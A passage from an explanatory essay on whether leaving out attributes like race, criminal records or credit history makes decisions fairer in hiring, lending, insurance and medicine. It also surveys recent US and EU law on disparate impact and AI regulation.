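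Kaestner and Wang extended the data to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They found that employment among young Black men fell by three to four percentage points up to 2014 and rose by two points after that, with no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs. An effect that large from laws covering so few jobs is hard to believe, and Kaestner and Wang suggest that it may be spurious. They also think the laws may have little effect because enforcement is difficult and many employers were already willing to hire people with records.

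The experiment and the later surveys can both be right. Employers may call back fewer Black applicants without much change in total employment, if the applicants find work elsewhere or if few employers follow the law. There is good evidence that hiding records can increase racial discrimination at the first stage of hiring, but much weaker evidence that the laws have reduced Black men's overall employment.

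The laws may not help people with records much either. Rose, in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, found in employment and conviction records from Seattle that a 2013 law had negligible effects on their work and earnings. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, studied 22,946 applications at a public medical centre in Texas that had dropped the question about criminal records in 2014. People with records did not make up a larger share of those who received conditional offers afterwards, and people convicted of drink-driving may have received slightly fewer. Managers seem to have relied more on other traits associated with a record. The study had no comparison group, because the centre applied the policy to all its staff at once, and no data on race.

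Government jobs may be an exception. A study by Terry-Ann Craigie, which the Collateral Consequences Resource Center describes in *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*, found that ban-the-box laws increased public employment among people with criminal records and showed no sign of racial stereotyping. Public employers may follow such rules more closely than private ones.

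In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III*, the law professor Noah Zatz objects to blaming ban-the-box laws for employers' prejudice. He also argues that critics who compare the racial effects of having the box and removing it ignore how harms accumulate. He is right that employers who stereotype are responsible for doing so, but legislators still have to predict how employers will behave. His argument supports enforcing discrimination law alongside the ban more than it supports expecting the ban to work alone.

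### Bans on credit checks

Some US states have also barred employers from checking applicants' credit reports. These bans seem a natural application of Hellman's principle, since bad credit can result from injustice.

People with money trouble seem to benefit from bans on employer credit checks. Friedberg, Hynes and a co-author compared states that passed bans at different times, looking at unemployed people who had recently struggled to pay their expenses. The bans raised the rate at which these people found jobs by about 28%.

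Yet Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised the rate at which newly hired Black workers lost their jobs involuntarily by 4 points. They attribute this to employers learning less from interviews and other screening tools when the applicant is Black. They estimate that random error in these tools has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white ones.

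Under Phelps's formula, such a difference leads an employer to give less weight to a Black applicant's interview. Suppose the employer gives a white applicant's interview a weight of one half. An error with a standard deviation 60% higher has a variance about 2.6 times as large, so the weight for a Black applicant falls to 0.28. If each applicant scores 10 points above their group's average, the employer raises its estimate by 5 points for the white applicant and by less than 3 for the Black applicant. A good credit report would have helped the Black applicant more, because the employer learned less from the interview.

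These findings are compatible because a ban helps people with bad credit, which employers can no longer see, but takes away a way for people with good credit to stand out. *“No More Credit Score”*, a paper on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but that employers asked for more education and experience. The paper suggests that young people, Black workers and people with middling to low scores did relatively worse. Similarly, according to EconoFact, other research has found that allowing employers to test for drugs raises employment among low-skilled Black men by 7–30%, perhaps because employers otherwise use race as a sign of drug use.

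### Flexible models and thin credit files

A lender can also lose information by using a simple model that misses patterns in the data. A more flexible model makes predictions more accurate, but some groups may benefit much more than others.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same average debt. Everyone in A has a medium debt, while half of B has a low debt and half a high one. The default rate rises with debt, slowly at first and then steeply. A flexible model can fit this curve, while a simple one can only fit a straight line.

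| Debt | Who has it | True default rate | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Half of B | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Medium | All of A | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| High | Half of B | 13% | 11% | 13% |

The flexible model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, but it lowers the predicted risk for everyone in A and raises it for everyone in B. The slides *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2023) use a similar curve to explain why a group whose members differ more from one another can lose from better statistics.

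Fuster and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine learning models, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, the machine learning predictions made interest rates more unequal both between and within groups. Most of the increase in inequality came from the models' flexibility, and less from their ability to infer borrowers' race from other data. FinRegLab, a research organisation, adds in a summary that the better predictions would probably raise approvals in every group, although average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These results are simulated from past loans, so they do not show what happened when lenders adopted such models.

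A flexible model cannot help much if an applicant's file contains little information. People who have had few loans, or have only recently started borrowing, have what lenders call a *thin file*. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million anonymised Americans to data on their mortgages, incomes and ethnicity. To estimate whether rejected mortgage applicants would have repaid, they checked whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

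VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7–9% less accurate at predicting default for minority and low-income applicants. Accuracy here means how reliably the score ranks someone who will default as riskier than someone who will not. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap, even with machine learning and hundreds of facts from each credit file. Differences in what the files contained, such as the number of loans and the length of the credit history, explained about half of the gap.

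Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for everyone. This cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. For minority applicants, nearly half of the additional approvals went to people whom it had been inefficient to reject. The simulation keeps the rest of the market fixed and leaves out interest rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

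Many disadvantaged applicants have trouble borrowing because lenders know too little about them. A refusal prolongs the problem, because someone who cannot borrow cannot build a record of repaying loans. Checking rent records, as the refused applicant from B asked the lender to do, might help these applicants more than removing an attribute.

Deleting old information can still help the people it concerns. US law requires credit agencies to remove bankruptcy records after seven or ten years. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, removing them raises credit scores by 17 points and lowers the interest rate on new car loans by about a quarter of a percentage point.

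### When an extra loan hurts the borrower

Even if leaving out an attribute gets more people approved, approval may not be good for them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a model in which a loan changes the borrower's credit score. In their simulations, repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If a borrower has a chance *ρ* of repaying, the expected change is

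$$\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho)$$

A loan benefits the borrower on average if the chance of repayment, *ρ*, is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan breaks even when that chance is 80%, the same threshold as the lender's. Borrowers with a chance between 67% and 80% would therefore gain on average from loans the bank does not want to make. Below 67%, a loan harms both the borrower and the bank on average.

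If the lender has to approve 80% of both groups, it must lend to 400 low earners in B as well as the 400 high earners. The high earners gain an average of 52.5 points each, or 21 points per member of B. The effect of the extra loans depends on how many of the low earners repay.

| Repayment rate of the 400 low earners | Average change in their scores | Average change across group B |
|---|---|---|
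| No extra loans | – | +21 |
| 75% | +19 | +28.5 |
| 67% | 0 | +21 |
| 60% | −15 | +15 |
| 40% | −60 | −3 |

At the lender's actual repayment rate of 60%, group B still improves, but less than it would have without the extra loans. If flexible instalments raised repayment to 75%, the same loans would benefit the group.

Liu and colleagues prove that a group's average score can rise, stay the same or fall when a bank must approve groups at equal rates, or must approve people who would repay at equal rates across groups. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average, provided that it loses relatively more from a default than the borrower does, but it may leave a group with much less than it could have gained.

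They applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times what it earned. When defaults are that expensive, the bank turns away many people who would benefit from a loan, so requiring it to lend more does less harm. Fairness rules are also more likely to help if the bank underestimates how often a group repays.

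The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions. In the model, a refusal also has no effect on the applicant, although someone refused a car loan may lose a job they can't reach without a car. And a credit score is only part of a person's welfare, since a borrower who defaults may still have used the loan to pay for training that raises their income. But the model shows why counting approvals is not enough to judge a policy.

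Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, extend it to ask whether a fairer policy can also reduce the lender's later costs. It can if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point would cost less to serve in future after being accepted than after being refused. With the numbers above, a borrower at the 80% threshold gains 30 points on average, so slightly more generous lending could produce better customers. This condition is enough only if the policy never lowers either group's approval rate. If it refuses more people in the better-off group, the lender's gains from one group must also outweigh its losses from the other.

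Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's decisions can become more accurate because borrowers have become worse off, so greater accuracy does not necessarily mean success. It is hard to predict whether someone with a 60% chance of repaying will repay, but after a default has ruined their finances, the lender can refuse them with confidence.

### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Some medical formulas have included race, and removing it changes who gets treatment. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. In studies, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. A widely used formula from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

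The multiplier made Black patients look healthier. In the United States, a patient can start earning waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A patient with an estimate of 18 before the multiplier would qualify, but if the doctor recorded the patient as Black, the estimate would rise to 20.9 and the patient would have to get sicker before qualifying.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared several formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median error in the same units as the threshold of 20.

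| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New formula fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting race from the existing formula made the error for Black patients larger and reversed its direction. Fitting a new formula without race spread the error more evenly, but increased it for everyone else. The best alternative was to also measure cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys remove from the blood, whose level depends less on muscle. A formula that used creatinine and cystatin C but not race was more accurate than the new creatinine formula, with a smaller difference between the groups.

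American kidney specialists recommended the formulas without race in 2021. The national transplant network then banned race-based estimates, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. By spring 2024, more than 14,000 had received credit, averaging about two years. Because donor kidneys are scarce, moving these patients up the list made others wait longer. A lower estimate of kidney function can also disadvantage Black patients, for example by ruling out a drug or preventing them from donating a kidney to a relative.

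Doctors test lung function by comparing how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas set the expected amount lower for Black patients, whose measured lung capacity is lower on average. A man who breathes out 3 litres has 75% of normal capacity if the expected amount is 4 litres. If the formula lowers that amount to 3.5 litres because he is Black, he has 86% and may seem healthy. Body proportions may explain part of the average difference in capacity, but polluted air and poverty also damage lungs. To the extent that injustice exposed Black people to these, the older formulas treated the damage as normal.

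In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a lung-function formula that does not use race. Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated what would change if the whole country adopted it. About 12.5 million Americans would be newly classified as having impaired breathing or no longer classified that way. The number classified as having impairment without blocked airways would rise 141% among Black people and fall 69% among white people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. The formula without race predicted symptoms and deaths about as well as the old one.

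If race were left out of the formula used to assess lung function, more Black patients would get a diagnosis and compensation, but some could lose access to jobs that require healthy lungs, such as firefighting, or to surgery that doctors consider too risky for people with weak lungs. These projections come from applying the formulas with and without race to existing data, and do not show whether patients' health would improve.

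### When leaving an attribute out is likely to help

The kidney and hiring cases differ most in what replaced the missing attribute. Doctors who stopped using race could measure cystatin C, which gives more information about the individual patient. Employers who could not see criminal records could still see names, which gave them less information about the individual and more about the group. Removing an attribute is therefore safer if a better one is available, and an institution that bans an attribute should supply the replacement. Removing race carried a similar risk in the college admissions simulation, where it hid the fact that the same school record predicted different grades for different racial groups.

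Whether leaving an attribute out helps people also depends on what a favourable decision gives them. A disability payment helps whoever receives it, as does the housing or training that Mayson would have officials offer to people with high risk scores, but a loan may leave the borrower worse off. In the lending model, approving someone with a 60% chance of repaying lowers their credit score by 15 points on average, so a lender who ignores income to help low earners could harm many of them.

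Some mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. An employer who interviews an unsuitable applicant loses an hour, whereas a doctor who misjudges a patient's kidney function may prescribe a harmful dose. When mistakes do little harm, an institution can leave out an informative attribute at first and check it later, as ban-the-box laws intend employers to do with criminal records. However, the institution may use group averages instead to avoid even the small effort of checking.

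None of this settles which members of a disadvantaged group should benefit. Hiding bad credit helps people who have it at the expense of similar people who don't, though both may have suffered the same discrimination. A ban looks best when few people would have gained from showing a good record. Parole decisions that ignore relatives' crimes may be close to such a case, since Dressel and Farid's formula suggests that predictions would be almost as accurate without them. Ignoring those crimes would help Brett and do little harm to a prisoner from a law-abiding family.

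Removing an attribute cannot repair a model trained on the wrong label. The hospital tool was trained to predict spending and never used race, so removing race could not have fixed it. Removing the attribute is also not a good remedy for the lender in the example, because the lender has nothing else to judge applicants by and its loans can hurt those who default.

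## Who should bear the cost of discounting a prediction

A real difference in risk remains even when a decision ignores it. If an insurer charges abuse victims the ordinary price, their claims still cost as much, and the insurer's owners, its other customers or taxpayers have to make up the difference. If an employer passes over the most skilled applicant, that applicant loses the job. Using the prediction also burdens the people it counts against.

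### A single price for unequal risks

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. It expects yearly claims of 200 from each of 100 high-risk customers and 100 from each of the other 900. Expected claims total 110,000, so ignoring overheads, the insurer can break even by charging everyone 110. The high-risk customers' extra risk adds 10,000 to the total, and the table shows four ways to pay for it.

| Arrangement | High-risk customer pays | Low-risk customer pays | Paid by others |
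|---|---|---|---|
| Price by risk | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Single price | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Insurer absorbs the cost | 100 | 100 | 10,000 from its owners |
| State pays a subsidy | 100 | 100 | 10,000 from taxpayers |

If only one insurer adopts the single price, it will struggle to keep it. A rival that prices by risk can offer low-risk customers insurance for 100. If 450 of them leave, average claims among the remaining 550 customers rise to 118. The insurer then has to raise its price, which gives more low-risk customers a reason to leave. Once all 900 have left, the price is 200 and the high-risk customers have gained nothing. The single price also attracts high-risk customers from other companies. If 100 of them joined, average claims would rise to 118 even if nobody left.

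Hellman therefore concludes that a law binding every insurer may be necessary for abused women such as Amy to pay the ordinary rate. Such a law stops rivals from undercutting the single price, but people can still go without insurance. If 300 low-risk customers decided 110 was too much and dropped their insurance, the price for everyone else would rise to 114.

Lenders face the same pressure. Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves 400 low earners from B as well as all 1,200 high earners, and charges everyone the same interest. If defaulters repay nothing, the lender must charge 21% to break even, compared with 11% if it lent only to high earners, so high earners would have good reason to borrow elsewhere.

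### Who has a reason to pay

The wrongdoer is the obvious person to pay. Hellman accepts that people should put right the injustices they are responsible for, and if anyone owes Amy the extra premium, her abuser does. But he may have no money, and asking him for it could put her in danger. Employers who turned away members of group B decades ago may no longer exist.

Hellman also mentions duties of people who have benefited from an injustice. A worker who got a good job because the employer would not consider applicants from B has benefited, and perhaps his children have too. Such duties do not justify a single insurance price, because the low-risk customers gained nothing from Amy's abuse. They would not justify charging everyone in group A either, since some of them may never have competed with anyone from B.

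The state has a stronger duty to pay when it caused the harm, as with Aliyah's underfunded school or the federal redlining maps. Even when it did not cause the harm, it can tax people according to their means, whereas under a single price a low-risk cleaner pays the same 10 as a low-risk surgeon. But the legislature may never approve the money. A law ordering companies to ignore a risk is easier to pass because it requires no new tax, though it also makes the cost harder to see.

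Under Hellman's own principle, whoever makes the decision has the reason to help, because they choose the criteria. This argument is better at showing who should act than who should pay, because companies can often pass the cost on to others.

An insurer can spread the cost over many customers, but when an employer has one vacancy, the whole loss falls on one applicant. In the earlier example of two job applicants, if the employer hires the lower scorer, who attended an underfunded school, the higher scorer doesn't get the job. The higher scorer may be just as poor and had no part in underfunding the school. Similarly, if the lender has money for only 1,200 loans and gives 600 to each group, 200 high earners in A don't get loans they would otherwise have received.

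It therefore seems fairest to spread most of the cost widely, through taxes or a rule that applies to every firm. Decision-makers should pay for the work only they can do, such as checking whether a job requirement predicts performance or whether rent records would identify reliable borrowers.

### Laws protecting victims of abuse

Most US states have made other insurance customers pay in cases like Amy's. Hellman cites a 2015 article by Emily Wilson, who counted 42 states that prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. Ordinary discrimination law does not cover injustices unrelated to the mistreatment of protected groups, so legislators had to write specific rules.

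Such rules cost other customers little because they protect few people. Suppose 20 of the 100 high-risk customers are victims of abuse and the other 80 have serious illnesses. If the law protects only the 20, the insurer can charge them and the low-risk customers 102 each. The 80 ill customers still pay 200, although they are no riskier than the victims and did not choose their illnesses either. Anyone who thinks misfortune matters as much as injustice will want to protect them too, which would raise the price for everyone else to 110.

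A law that bans insurers from asking about domestic violence also needs to cover the effects of abuse. Otherwise, an insurer can still charge more for the injuries or depression that the violence caused.

### Disparate impact and business necessity

US employment law places a more limited burden on the decision-maker. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Duke Power had confined Black workers to the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina plant. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company required new applicants for its better jobs to have finished high school and pass two aptitude tests.

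These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the Court noted that Black people in the state had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. The company had not shown that the requirements predicted how well people would do the work. The Court held that good intentions were no defence, and that an employer could use such requirements only if they were related to the job.

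In 1989 the Court made these cases harder for workers to win. Congress largely reversed that change with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the employment statute. An employer must show that a requirement with a disparate impact is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, workers can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs and exclude fewer people.

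The employer therefore pays to test its requirements and must drop those that do not work. Aliyah's employer can still reject her if the job really needs the skills she lacks, so she still bears that part of the harm from her bad schooling.

Eidelson distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of such rules. Under the weaker version, an employer must prove that a practice serves its ordinary goals best, but need not sacrifice any of those goals. Under the stronger version, the benefit to the employer must also be large enough to justify the harm of excluding more people from a disadvantaged group. Suppose one hiring test selects workers who produce $50,000 a year on average, and another selects workers who produce $49,000 but halves the gap between groups. The employer could keep the first test under the weaker rule. Under the stronger rule, it would have to switch to the second test unless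 the extra $1,000 per worker justified the additional exclusion.

Hellman notes that many other countries restrict indirect discrimination more broadly than the United States does, and thinks fully accepting her principle would favour their approach. But she also sees some sense in American law treating neutral rules with unequal effects more leniently than open classification by race or sex, which is more likely to demean people.

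### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law is closer to Eidelson's stronger version. The EU's 2000 racial equality directive forbids neutral rules that put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers goods and services as well as jobs. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a sex discrimination case about job-sharing, the EU's highest court said that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more.

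A European lender could still defend its use of income, since avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim. A court could ask whether another method, such as checking rent records, would avoid about as many defaults while excluding fewer people. Since the *Test-Achats* ruling, insurers can no longer use this defence for setting premiums directly by sex, so customers of the lower-risk sex now share the cost of the other sex's claims.

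The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that score borrowers, select job applicants or price life and health insurance. Developers must examine their training data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU institutions agreed in May to delay them (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

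The European Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply before the technical standards were ready. Civil society groups objected that the delay would leave people unprotected for longer. The older rules on indirect discrimination still apply, but without the required documentation, a refused applicant will find it harder to show what a model did.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

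*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in April, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and should treat people as individuals. According to the order, unequal results create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, so businesses have to consider race and racially balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits. The order says this makes them hesitate to use good tests, which also hurts job seekers whose skills those tests would have revealed. It concludes that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution.

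Civil rights groups reply in The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law. The business necessity defence supports their view, because an employer can keep a well-tested requirement even if the results are unequal. But proving necessity costs money and the outcome is uncertain, so some employers may, as the order claims, prefer to equalise their numbers quietly. That is a stronger reason to make the defence clearer and cheaper than to let employers use requirements that predict nothing.

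The executive order directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review pending ones and start removing disparate impact from their regulations. Because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, workers can still bring their own cases under the 1991 Act.

The change has gone furthest in lending. For decades, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be illegal because of its results. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, removed the test, and its *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB concludes that the Act's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, does not refer to the effects of an action.

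The new rule also prevents lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve people who might otherwise be unable to borrow. This regulation therefore no longer requires the lender in the example to justify refusing so many people in B, and the lender cannot set up such a program for B's members. It could still offer one to low earners of every race.

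The US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) summarises who the bureau expects to gain and lose. The bureau expects lenders to save on compliance and lawsuits but lacks the data to say how much. Some borrowers may get lower prices or faster decisions if lenders pass on the savings, while others may lose legal protection or find it harder to get credit. The bureau therefore expects the change to move some of the cost onto borrowers, but has not estimated whether the gains are larger.

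The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most opposed, and adopted it unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued. They say the rule reverses 50 years of protection and invites discrimination against groups that lenders have long excluded. They also argue that the statute permits disparate-impact claims, so the CFPB had no authority to remove them.

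According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, the case may reach the Supreme Court, and the CFPB may well win there because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The rule has been in force since July 21, 2026, and the parties will not finish filing their arguments until January 12, 2027.

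### Colorado's two laws

States can go further than federal law, and in 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. Its effective date was postponed to June 30, 2026. The AI company xAI sued to stop the law that April, and the federal government joined the case. On April 27 a court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, so the first law never took effect.

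DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires companies to tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. People can then ask to correct mistaken data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained person reconsider the decision.

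Supporters quoted in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* say that people who lose a job or a home because of an automated system deserve to know the criteria and correct mistakes, and that businesses should be able to reasonably comply with the law. But a right to correct mistakes does little for a low earner in B, whose recorded income is accurate, and the bill does not require companies to correct predictions or scores. Human review could help this applicant only if the reviewer considered other evidence, such as rent records.

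Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and the new law determines who pays if an automated decision violates them. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the company using the system. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Without this rule, a large developer could make every small employer that buys its software accept the whole risk. A developer is not liable under this provision if a customer uses the system in a way the developer did not intend or advertise.

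Businesses still object to the cost. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says that Colorado has published no estimate of the cost of compliance. The Chamber wants at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected in late November that the law would apply from January 1, 2027.

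### Whether fairness rules make models give false results

In December 2025, President Trump signed another order, this one against state AI laws. The order says Colorado's 2024 law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups (Federal Register, 2025). It directs the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws.

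The warning holds for some ways of reducing a disparity but not others. The lender's model gives low earners a 60% chance of repaying. Changing the score to 80% for low earners in B would make the output false, but approving them despite a 60% score would not. If the lender removed income from the model, everyone would score 78%, which is accurate for applicants as a whole but less informative about each one. And if the model had been trained on biased labels, as the hospital tool was, correcting them would make its output more accurate.

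A price can also differ from a prediction. An insurer that charges Amy 110 can still record expected claims of 200 and set aside enough money to pay them.

The complaint is stronger when a law regulates developers, as Colorado's 2024 law did. A developer that sells only a score does not control the lender's threshold, so it can reduce a disparity only by changing the model. A cautious developer might have adjusted its scores until approval rates matched, even though the law did not require developers to misstate probabilities.

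When the Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's case, it argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparate impact. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. This equal protection argument does not depend on whether the scores are true. Lowering the threshold only for B would be the most honest way to reduce the disparity because it would keep the lender's scores accurate, but it would also be the most vulnerable to this argument because it would openly treat applicants differently by race.

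A defender of the exemption can answer that making up for past discrimination is different from practising it. Colorado replaced the law before the case reached a final judgment, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Measures that do not classify people by race or sex, such as laws protecting abuse victims, largely avoid the constitutional objection. The lender could also avoid classifying people this way by lowering its threshold for low earners in both groups. This would help the 200 low earners in A as well, but it would cost more, because 320 of the 800 low earners would default, compared with 240 if the lender approved only those in B. A state that wanted lenders to do this could cover some of the losses, which would move that part of the cost from other borrowers to taxpayers.
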